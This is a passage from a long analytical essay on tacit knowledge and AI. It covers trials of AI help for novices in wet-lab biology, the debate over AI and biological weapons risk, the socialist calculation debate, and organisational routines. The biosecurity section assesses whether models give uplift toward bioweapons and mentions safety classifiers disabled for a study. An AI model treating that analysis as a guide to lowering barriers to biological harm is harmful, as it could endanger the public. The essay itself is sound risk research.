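Models gave no advantage on one long task, where beginners scored 53% with them and 58% without. Both groups had received the most important published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature. If so, part of the benefit on other tasks came from finding and explaining explicit knowledge, which is easier than supplying know-how that nobody has written down. But the result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out some of the participants' instructions and some models refused to answer.

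Written tests also tend to be tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new test in November 2026, notes that older ones rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers. Someone at the bench has to deal with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A person with trained senses has often done part of the work before the model receives the question, as in the trials of MYCIN and MAI-DxO.

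### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

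Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and nobody was allowed to help them. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

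The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). For cell culture alone, the success rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without. If models had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a slightly wider gap. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

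Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% chance that the help had any benefit. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the completion rate was higher in the group with language models. The language models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further in them, even when they did not finish.

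### What nine completions can show

If one more person with a model had completed the three tasks, the two groups would have had nearly the same success rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, a ratio of about 2.1, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect they had expected. They calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

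Forecasters had also been too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the results. According to Hong's group, the forecasts for the three tasks were 27% with models and 12% without.

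Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This conclusion is reasonable if a large effect means enabling most beginners to do the work, since 73 of the 77 people who could use models did not complete the three tasks. But they had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about a month of full-time work, so the trial can't show how many would have succeeded in six months.

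The cell culture result is more informative about tacit knowledge. Experts expected this task to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded with no mentor and no AI. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Collins argued that scientists pass on some knowledge only by pointing and demonstrating. Online video apparently provides enough demonstration for this task.

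Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Participants who used the models most were not clearly more successful at cell culture than those who used them least. The model group may have missed some of the potential help, since 40% of them never uploaded an image, which a model needs to assess the health of cells.

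A smaller study had somewhat more encouraging results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, the group using it would still have had at least three of the four successes about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the total without it as three, but its results for the separate attempts add up to two. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the study does not show what the participants could have done alone.

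The pilot revealed one way AI help can fail at the bench. While preparing the study, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, thinking that beginners would prefer it to text. It frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to written instructions. The o1 model largely avoided the mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

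### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

After the Active Site results came out, some people took them as confirmation that tacit knowledge was the barrier, while others blamed the models of the time. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to find out. They published the results as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

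In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and pick a suitable method for joining them before doing any work by hand. These choices need no manual skill, since someone can work them out on a computer from the sequences. Of the 77 participants with language models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. By that count, only 12 of 56 people, or 21%, went on to finish the hands-on step, so it looked as if clumsiness or inexperience in the lab had stopped most of them.

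But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked each person's last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%.

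In the conversations, models often gave incorrect advice. They also responded badly to poorly written questions, which beginners are likely to ask. The 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find more uplift. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12.

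That figure is only an illustration, because nobody can tell how the other 31 would have done with a better plan. The 29 who got the planning right may also have been more careful or more able, which would have helped them at the bench too. The reanalysis also counted only the last attempt, so it would have recorded a planning failure for someone who began with the right pieces, failed through poor technique, and then switched to the wrong pieces in the hope of fixing the problem. The opposite error could also occur, since some of the 17 people who failed with a workable plan may have followed bad advice about the hands-on steps.

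The reanalysis shows that at least part of the failure in the trial came from mistakes in reasoning about explicit information, not from a lack of tacit knowledge. Models have since become better at such reasoning, so the trial is weak evidence about what beginners could do with a 2026 model, though better advice would probably not have been enough for everyone.

### The dispute over biological risk

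This matters for public safety because many people have counted on tacit knowledge to stop untrained people from misusing biology. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires skills people cannot put into words. They divided the work into elements that text can describe, and judged that models available in 2024 could guide a user through an important part of it.

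Brent and McKelvey also pointed to people who had done difficult technical work without formal training, such as the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his attack in 2011. Such cases show that this is possible, but not how common it is, because people who try and give up rarely become known. Making explosives also does not require keeping organisms alive, as much biological work does. The bigger weakness is that Brent and McKelvey assessed the models' written guidance without having anyone try to follow it in a laboratory. In the Active Site trial, beginners with models did much worse than the models' test scores had suggested.

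Jia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They rank skills by how long they take to learn. At the intermediate levels, they estimate that learning to run a whole procedure in order, or to recognise a well-known fault such as contamination, takes weeks to months, while learning to adapt a procedure to new equipment or conditions takes months to years. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but argue that the simplest ways of causing harm need only basic skills. These skills are widely taught, and people can carry out many procedures without performing them perfectly. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems.

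Most of those students had teachers, so the numbers mainly show that basic skills are quick to teach. The cell culture result is better evidence that people can learn them alone. The trial's participants had more trouble than expected with measuring small volumes accurately, which Jia and colleagues place among the easiest skills. So few passed at first that the organisers relaxed the standard on the second day to let participants move on to other tasks. This is consistent with the ranking, which allows weeks to learn a manual technique without supervision. The low completion rate fits the ranking too, since a month's worth of laboratory time was short for learning a whole procedure.

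By contrast, Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, and that reading the entire internet would not provide them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley develops this case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that untrained people cannot tell whether a model's advice is right, and that even with correct instructions they lack the skill to carry out each step or adjust for differences in water, equipment and materials.

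The reanalysis supports her point about checking advice, since 27 people took the wrong pieces of DNA to the bench. The computer-based study by Zhang's group also supports it, because people using models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. But beginners have less need to spot bad advice if models rarely give it, so this objection weakens as models improve.

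Her argument about the later stages of a weapons programme depends less on how good the models are. She objects that most assessments consider only how someone might design or produce a biological agent, though turning it into a weapon takes several more stages, each with its own skills and risks of failure. The Active Site trial did not test any of this. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly or combine the separate tasks into one project.

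The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different outcomes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the full development of a weapon, from choosing an agent to producing it at larger scale and spreading it, whereas Jia and colleagues ask what the simplest way of causing harm would require. The need for basic skills could do little to prevent a crude attack, even if a military weapon still requires expert judgement and teamwork. A trial in which beginners do standard tasks can help show how quickly people learn the basics, but not which skills an attacker would need.

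### Help for scientists who already have the skills

Trained scientists can carry out a model's suggestions and notice when one makes no sense, so they may benefit in ways that beginners do not. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, to improve a common method of joining pieces of DNA and getting the result into bacteria. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations at a time, scientists tried them, and the model used the reported results to propose the next set. The scientists answered clarifying questions but otherwise gave it no guidance.

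After five rounds, GPT-5 found a new way to join the DNA that made the method about 2.6 times as efficient. It used two proteins that, to OpenAI's knowledge, nobody had combined in this way for a laboratory method. A separate set of 13 suggestions for getting DNA into the bacteria produced a larger improvement, about 36-fold. The best was a simple change in how to prepare the cells. Scientists usually avoid such handling because they consider the cells fragile, but the cells tolerated it. Together, the two changes gave 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA.

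The usual caution about handling these cells is a good example of laboratory craft, and in this case it had kept people from finding an improvement. An outsider can sometimes benefit from not sharing the habits of a trade. The model also learned from experimental results, which counts against the claim that it cannot gain knowledge missing from text. But it learned only because skilled people did the laboratory work. When a robot carried out one of the protocols, it produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did, although the relative improvement was similar.

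The problem also suited the model unusually well because each round took only a day or two and gave a countable result. OpenAI compared the new method with a standard commercial one, not with what experienced scientists could have achieved in the same number of attempts without GPT-5. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the 79-fold improvement required AI. Several variations that looked good in the early rounds also did less well when the scientists retested them.

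Across science, AI seems to be speeding up the work around experiments more than the experiments themselves. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a survey of 637 scientists. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, such as doing experiments and collecting data. About 41% said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent users of AI.

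Such a backlog can grow even if AI has not become worse at helping with experiments. Suppose a project needs four weeks of reading, planning and analysis and six weeks at the bench. If AI cut the four weeks to zero, the project would still take six weeks, so it would go only about 1.7 times as fast. A lack of know-how may account for part of those six weeks, but so may a lack of equipment or the time cells need to grow. The survey does not separate these causes, so it is weak evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier.

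Checking the AI's work takes time too. Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who helped to lead the survey, told Hall that the time needed for checking varies a lot between fields. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to check a prediction about it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats validating AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science.

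The people who plan research and the people who do the physical work could use different kinds of help. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) draws on interviews with laboratory and field staff, who are often junior. It lists possibilities such as hands-free instructions, warnings before a serious mistake, support for a shaky hand, and reminders of what went wrong for colleagues. A chatbot trained on more text would provide little of this unless it could also follow what was happening at the bench.

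### Choosing the next experiment

Experienced scientists also have to decide which experiments are worth doing, a judgement that usually takes years to develop. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested this judgement in AI agents in *LabBench*, using 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. They gave the agents the information available at the time, withheld the laboratory's decision, and asked for the next step. They then marked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on that decision.

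The best of the five agents tested, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents correctly identified what a piece of evidence was 47% of the time, but correctly chose or ranked options only 21% of the time. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In a study of drug response, for instance, four of the five agents designed the experiment that the laboratory had put first, but ranked it second.

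Reilly and colleagues then tested GPT-6 Astra on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding one sentence to the instructions for each. In the drug example, the added instruction was to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. The model got all five right, though it had only one try at each. The sentences contained no new biology, so the model already had the facts it needed but had failed to identify which ones mattered. Dreyfus thought this difficulty would defeat programs built from rules.

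The researchers work for Gamow Labs, which sells data for training AI on such tasks and so has an interest in showing that current models need it. The marking also assumes that each laboratory made the right choice, though another good scientist might have chosen differently. Even so, the failures on ranking are too consistent to be only a matter of taste. The people who wrote the hints already knew the answer, so the hints do not prove that the models need only one more sentence to match an expert's judgement. A scientist facing a new problem has to work out what to pay attention to without that help.

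## Can the knowledge scattered through an economy be gathered in one place?

Weapons programmes and laboratories mostly lacked the know-how for one difficult task, but an economy depends on local knowledge spread among millions of people, such as which warehouse has spare stock. From 1920 onwards, economists argued about whether a central authority could collect enough of this knowledge to plan production for a whole country. This dispute, called the socialist calculation debate, has revived because some economists think AI could now do much of the collecting.

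### Planning without a market

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He argued that a state that owned every mine and factory would have no way to find the cheapest method of making anything. Consumer goods might still have prices, since people could swap cigars for cigarettes. But steel and machines would have no prices because nobody would buy or sell them.

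Suppose a factory can make a batch of parts with 10 tonnes of steel and 200 hours of labour, or with 5 tonnes of steel and 300 hours. At $1,000 a tonne and $30 an hour, the first method costs $16,000 and the second $14,000. If steel falls to $500 a tonne, the costs become $11,000 and $11,500, making the first method cheaper. A planner without prices has no way to compare 5 tonnes of steel with 100 hours of labour.

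Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Jacek Kochanowicz describes Lange's scheme in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. The board would announce a price for steel and tell managers to produce as cheaply as they could, expanding output until the last unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price if managers wanted more steel than was available and lower it if steel piled up.

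Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that such schemes took the hardest part for granted. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one mind knew every resource, technique and want, but nobody does. Much of this information is what Hayek called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples were a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers, an estate agent who hears of temporary opportunities, and anyone who knows of a machine standing idle. He argued that such knowledge is useful only if the people who have it can act on it, or if someone consults them in time.

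### The price of tin

People with local knowledge still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. In his example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a source of supply has disappeared or because someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and people who use tin start to use less of it without knowing why it became scarcer.

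Suppose the price of tin rises from $20 to $25 a kilo. A can maker who gains only $22 from the last kilo he buys will cut back or switch to another material, while an electronics firm that gains $40 from it will go on buying. The can maker's switch raises demand for the substitute, so its price rises too and its other users economise. All this happens without the can maker telling anyone that the last kilo was worth $22 to him. A planning board would have to ask every user for that figure to get the same result.

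A price leaves out nearly everything about the cause of a shortage, which makes it easy to use, but it can also leave out things that matter. Today's price alone does not show whether the shortage will last a week or ten years, which a firm would want to know before redesigning its product. Mises himself pointed out that someone calculating the profit from a waterworks can count lost tourist income but not the beauty of the waterfall it might damage. Hayek accepted that the adjustments are never perfect and work less well when prices are rigid, and he claimed only that nobody had designed a better system.

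### Four separate problems

Hayek made at least four claims that people often summarise as "planners lack information". Better technology helps much more with some of the problems these claims describe than with others.

One problem is that there are too many figures to compute with. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that, with the help of computers, a fully balanced plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), by contrast, Lange wrote that his reply to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He also admitted there that some economic processes were too complex for any computer. More computing power directly addresses the problem of too many figures, and computers have since become far more than 30,000 times faster. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020)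 notes that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue.

Another claim is that people cannot transmit what they know to a central planning board. Hayek argued in 1945 that they cannot because the board would work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in quality or location. That was a fair objection to the statistics of the time, but a modern database can hold a separate record for every item in every shop. Scanners and sensors therefore remove much of the difficulty for facts that someone can count or type in, but they help less with skill. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek added that much useful knowledge is an ability to notice certain conditions, which people could not recite to a government agency. Whether AI can learn such abilities from recordings of people at work is a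 separate question.

Even facts that reach the centre may arrive too late. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) treats this delay as a separate problem from collecting the facts. A board that takes a month to process reports cannot fill an empty hold on a ship that sails tomorrow. Fast networks and computers solve most of the delay problem. A vehicle on Mars still has to make some decisions on its own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, but few shops need instructions faster than that.

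The remaining claim is that some of the facts do not exist until people trade and compete. The economist Lynne Kiesling gives an example in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*. If someone were unexpectedly asked what they would pay for a can of sparkling water, they probably could not say. They find out at the airport, when they have to choose between a can for $1.99 and a free drinking fountain. A computer cannot retrieve a preference that has not yet formed, and a sensor can record it only after the person has chosen. A planner could learn such facts by experiment, but the experiments would have to offer people real choices at prices they had to pay, which would be close to running a market.

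### When should headquarters be in charge?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies Hayek's question to the ownership of firms. Its model has two local managers and a headquarters, for example two café managers and the head office of a chain. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns her own. Before the business makes any money, each party decides how much effort to put into tasks such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, so people put in more if they expect to bargain for a larger share of the proceeds.

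Brynjolfsson and Hitzig calculate the shares using the Shapley value. They imagine the three parties joining the business one at a time, credit each with what it adds on arrival, and average those credits over all six possible orders. A manager arrives last in two of the six orders. In one order she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other three she arrives before headquarters and has to work alone, because the managers cannot team up without headquarters in the model. These three situations therefore have weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

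Let v be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and has only her own café to work in. Two numbers then describe the business:

- The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, measures the gain from running the cafés together. If headquarters directs both, the same effort is worth λv.
- The local autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how well a manager can do alone. With her café but without headquarters, her effort is worth αv.

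Let G be the value of the same effort when all three parties work together, which does not depend on who owns the cafés. If headquarters owns them, a manager on her own has nothing to work with, so her reward for extra effort is

G/3 + λv/6

If she owns her café, she can earn something alone, but in a partnership with headquarters there is only one café to run. Her reward is

G/3 + v/6 + αv/2

Central ownership gives the manager a stronger incentive if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' incentive to invest is never weaker when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive overall. Even if the condition fails, central ownership may be better if headquarters' investment matters a great deal. With α = 0.2 the threshold is 1.6, so coordination would have to make a manager's effort over 60% more valuable. If managers could achieve nothing alone,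 any gain from coordination would be enough.

Hayek's objection applies when each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it can use only one when it works with only that café's manager. The multiplier λ therefore disappears from the manager's reward, which falls to G/3 + v/6. If she owns her café, she also gets αv/2. Headquarters' incentives are now the same under both arrangements, so local ownership is better whenever a manager can do anything on her own, however large the gains from coordination.

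If AI can turn the manager's knowledge into a form that headquarters can hold, the knowledge can move with the café, and the original condition applies again. The table shows a manager's reward, excluding G/3, when α = 0.2 and λ = 2.

| | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge stays with the manager | 0.17v | 0.27v |
| Headquarters can acquire the knowledge | 0.33v | 0.27v |

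The only difference between the rows is whether the knowledge can move, and that is enough to change who should own the cafés.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider a headquarters that has all the knowledge but can process only K of its N cafés. If the managers are alike, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only 25 cafés needs a λ above about 4.8, while one that can handle all 100 needs a λ above about 1.2. More computing power therefore favours the centre in this model, but only once the knowledge can reach it.

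The algebra is correct, but it captures only part of Hayek's argument. All three parties end up working together under either arrangement, and ownership affects only how hard they try. In the model, headquarters never orders the wrong pastries because it lacks a fact, though that kind of mistake is closer to what worried Hayek. The model also assumes that only the managers have the local knowledge and that they have it from the start, so it doesn't cover knowledge that trade creates.

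### Early evidence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Much of their evidence comes from American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. The manager's responsibility, according to co-founder Debbi Fields, was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and headquarters staff, instead of local managers, came to decide what each store would stock.

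The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

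These trends fit the predictions, but most of them began long before AI could learn much tacit knowledge from data. They are better evidence of what firms can do with sales records and fast communications. Large chains also have other advantages, such as bargaining power over suppliers. The market share of the biggest firms is also weak evidence of who makes the decisions inside them, since a chain could expand while giving its managers more freedom.

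Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not continue. They also expect some decisions to stay local because AI handles rare cases poorly, the law may require human oversight, or people want a human judge or therapist. They think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

### Local people have AI too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well move power away from the centre. Headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains, while a franchise's manual already covers many of its local decisions. If AI makes the head office's skills available to everyone, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that their logic can also lead to this conclusion, but they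 still expect centralization where the gains from coordination are large.

Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, noting that 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by late 2024. That is good evidence of wide access to chatbots, but a restaurant owner with a chatbot still lacks the sales records of 1,000 other restaurants. The outcome probably depends on which is scarcer, skill, which a model can supply to anyone, or data, which the chain can keep to itself.

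Local AI could also make the planner's job harder. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines may multiply the contingencies that other machines have to account for. If thousands of firms use AI to revise their prices and products every day, a planner has to keep up with a much more complicated economy than the one Hayek described in 1945, so comparing the computers of 2026 with that earlier economy is misleading.

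### What people choose to report

Someone who holds useful knowledge may prefer to hide or distort it. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, counts getting truthful reports and preventing the gaming of targets among the problems that AI planning would still face. Hayek had similarly asked what would stop managers from cheating under Lange's scheme. Yuri Maltsev, a former economist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, gives an example in his foreword to Mises's essay. Soviet planners set an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs, so a manager could raise profits by spending more. At 10%, raising costs from 100 to 150 roubles would raise profit from 10 to 15. Maltsev was a fierce critic of socialism, but the incentive to overspend follows from the rule.

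Sensors can catch some lies, such as a false count of the stock in a warehouse. They are less useful when a manager seeks an easier target by understating how much a factory could produce, because they record only what it did produce. HumanProgress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* points out that people may also change their behavior and so make the planners' data unreliable, for example if entrepreneurs stop investing because they expect the state to seize their property, or if consumers hoard. Markets do not make people honest either, and firms keep many secrets from each other, but a buyer who exaggerates his need for tin has to pay for the extra.

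Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different objection in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. He doubted that AI could collect and process everything a market does, but thought that central planning would be dangerous even if it could. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, causing the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. This objection is mainly to concentrated power rather than to planners' ignorance, so better AI would make it stronger. Acemoglu also worried that the companies developing AI were already centralising information, and he favoured regulation to keep decisions dispersed.

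### Could a planner make the same discoveries?

Followers of Hayek usually emphasize the claim that trade creates knowledge. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) argues that AI can process information but cannot obtain knowledge that arises only when people act in a particular situation. On his view, planning inside a company works only because markets outside it supply prices. Walmart can plan what its stores will stock partly because it can see what suppliers charge and what workers will accept, so its success does not show that a whole economy could be planned the same way. An AI running a large company could also use prices, responding to a rise in the price of tin without knowing anything about the mines that produce it. Hayek's argument is therefore a much greater obstacle to an AI that tries to replace the market than to one that trades in it.

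Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* uses the Sony Walkman to illustrate discovery. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. Market research had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but Morita had noticed that people took large stereos to the beach and played music in their cars. Anyone could have noticed this, so an AI with enough observations might have made the same guess, though only putting the product on sale could show that the guess was right. The example was also chosen with hindsight, and people seldom tell the stories of executives who ignored their market research and lost money.

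The article's other example, from the economist Israel Kirzner, is less of a problem for AI. A mother pays five dollars for a toy that soothes her baby, then realises that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container. She could have made one at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts she needed but had not thought of combining them. A model trained on a wide range of text could be good at noticing such combinations, as Swanson was with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

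It is hard to test how much a planner would miss. Hayek admitted in his 1968 lecture that nobody can verify the theory of competition in the cases where it matters. Competition is needed only when observers don't already know the facts it is supposed to find, and then they can't tell how many it has missed. He relied instead on the better record of societies that use competition. But the planned economies of his time had poor computers and repressive governments, so their record is weak evidence about a planner with modern AI.

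Simulations have not yet settled this question. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares a single planner with systems that have many centres of decision, but acknowledges that its experiment does not yet include discovery. It proposes a harder test in which planners and firms would have to search for new technologies, make irreversible investments, and learn from their failures.

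## What do organisations know that their documents leave out?

People within a firm coordinate most of their work without prices. In an aircraft factory, the workers who paint the fuselages, hang the doors and inspect the results rely on drawings and schedules, but also on habits that nobody designed. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter called these habits routines and argued that they make up most of what a firm can do.

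### Routines

A routine is a regular pattern of work that several people carry out together. Each person has to know their own job and how to respond to signals from the others, such as a form, a phone call or a half-finished part arriving on a trolley. An inspector might know that doors fitted just after a shift change need a second look, and a planner might know to send parts early when the paint shop is behind. Neither needs to know the other's habit. Nelson and Winter concluded that no member of a firm, including its head, could fully describe how the firm does its work.

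In their account, an organisation remembers its routines mainly by carrying them out. Written procedures help, but they are incomplete, and a routine that people stop using decays even if the manual still exists. Routines also settle conflicts. Over the years, people reach an understanding about how fast to work and who may overrule whom, and few firms would put that in a manual.

A firm's know-how can therefore be hard to write down even if every piece of it is easy to state. Lenat found the same with common sense in Cyc. Nelson and Winter offered a theory rather than a measurement, but it implies that a firm should have trouble when it copies a routine to a new place or interrupts one. Researchers have studied both situations.

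### Why good practice spreads slowly

Two units of the same company have less reason than competitors to keep secrets from each other. If documents held most of what the better unit knew, the other could catch up by reading them. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), the management researcher Gabriel Szulanski surveyed people involved in 122 attempts to transfer a practice within eight companies.

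Szulanski found that three barriers to transferring a practice between units were more important than poor motivation, which managers often blame, for example when a unit resents ideas from elsewhere. The receiving unit often lacked absorptive capacity, the background knowledge it needed to recognise and use what it was given. Often nobody knew exactly why the practice worked, even where it worked well, which he called causal ambiguity. The third barrier was a distant or difficult relationship between the two units, since people usually have to ask each other many questions before a transfer succeeds.

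Szulanski may have underestimated motivation, because people may be slow to admit on a questionnaire that they did not want to cooperate. Of his other two barriers, a lack of absorptive capacity is probably less of a problem for an AI model trained on a wide range of text, at least for anything that resembles published practice. Causal ambiguity, like the unrecognised knowledge that Collins described, is harder to overcome. The chip maker Intel dealt with it through a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory reproduces everything about the original that might affect the process, unless there is a very strong reason to change it. The policy lets people copy a process without knowing which details matter, but only if they can inspect the original factory.

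### Learning curves

Researchers can't count routines, but they can measure how much cheaper a product becomes as a firm gains experience of making it. The usual formula is

cost per unit = a·n^(−b)

where n is the number of the unit in the production sequence, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly the firm learns. On an 80% curve, each doubling of output cuts the unit cost by a fifth. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. The value of b is then log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, and the hundredth unit costs about 23. Progress slows down because each further cut of a fifth takes twice as many units as the one before.

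T. P. Wright reported a curve of about this steepness for aircraft in 1936, and economists have since found learning curves in industries from shipbuilding to semiconductors. The curve shows that a firm has learned something, but not where the knowledge is. As Benkard (2000) explains in *Learning and Forgetting*, engineers in a chemical or semiconductor plant learn mostly by fine-tuning the process, and they can record the new settings. In aircraft assembly, most of the learning comes from workers getting better at their tasks through repetition, and much less of it is written down.

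### How Lockheed forgot

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard obtained the labour hours for each one. The hours fell as usual until plane 112, which took 226,000, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose to a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. Hours should not rise like this if a firm building the same aircraft only gains experience and never loses it.

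Benkard's explanation is that the firm gradually lost its experience. Demand was so unstable that output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year. Lockheed laid workers off when orders fell and often could not rehire them when orders recovered. Union seniority rules made this worse, because filling one vacancy from within could lead to as many as ten job changes, each moving someone into unfamiliar work.

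He modelled this by assuming that the firm keeps a fixed fraction δ of its experience E each month and adds the q planes it has just built:

next month's E = δE + q

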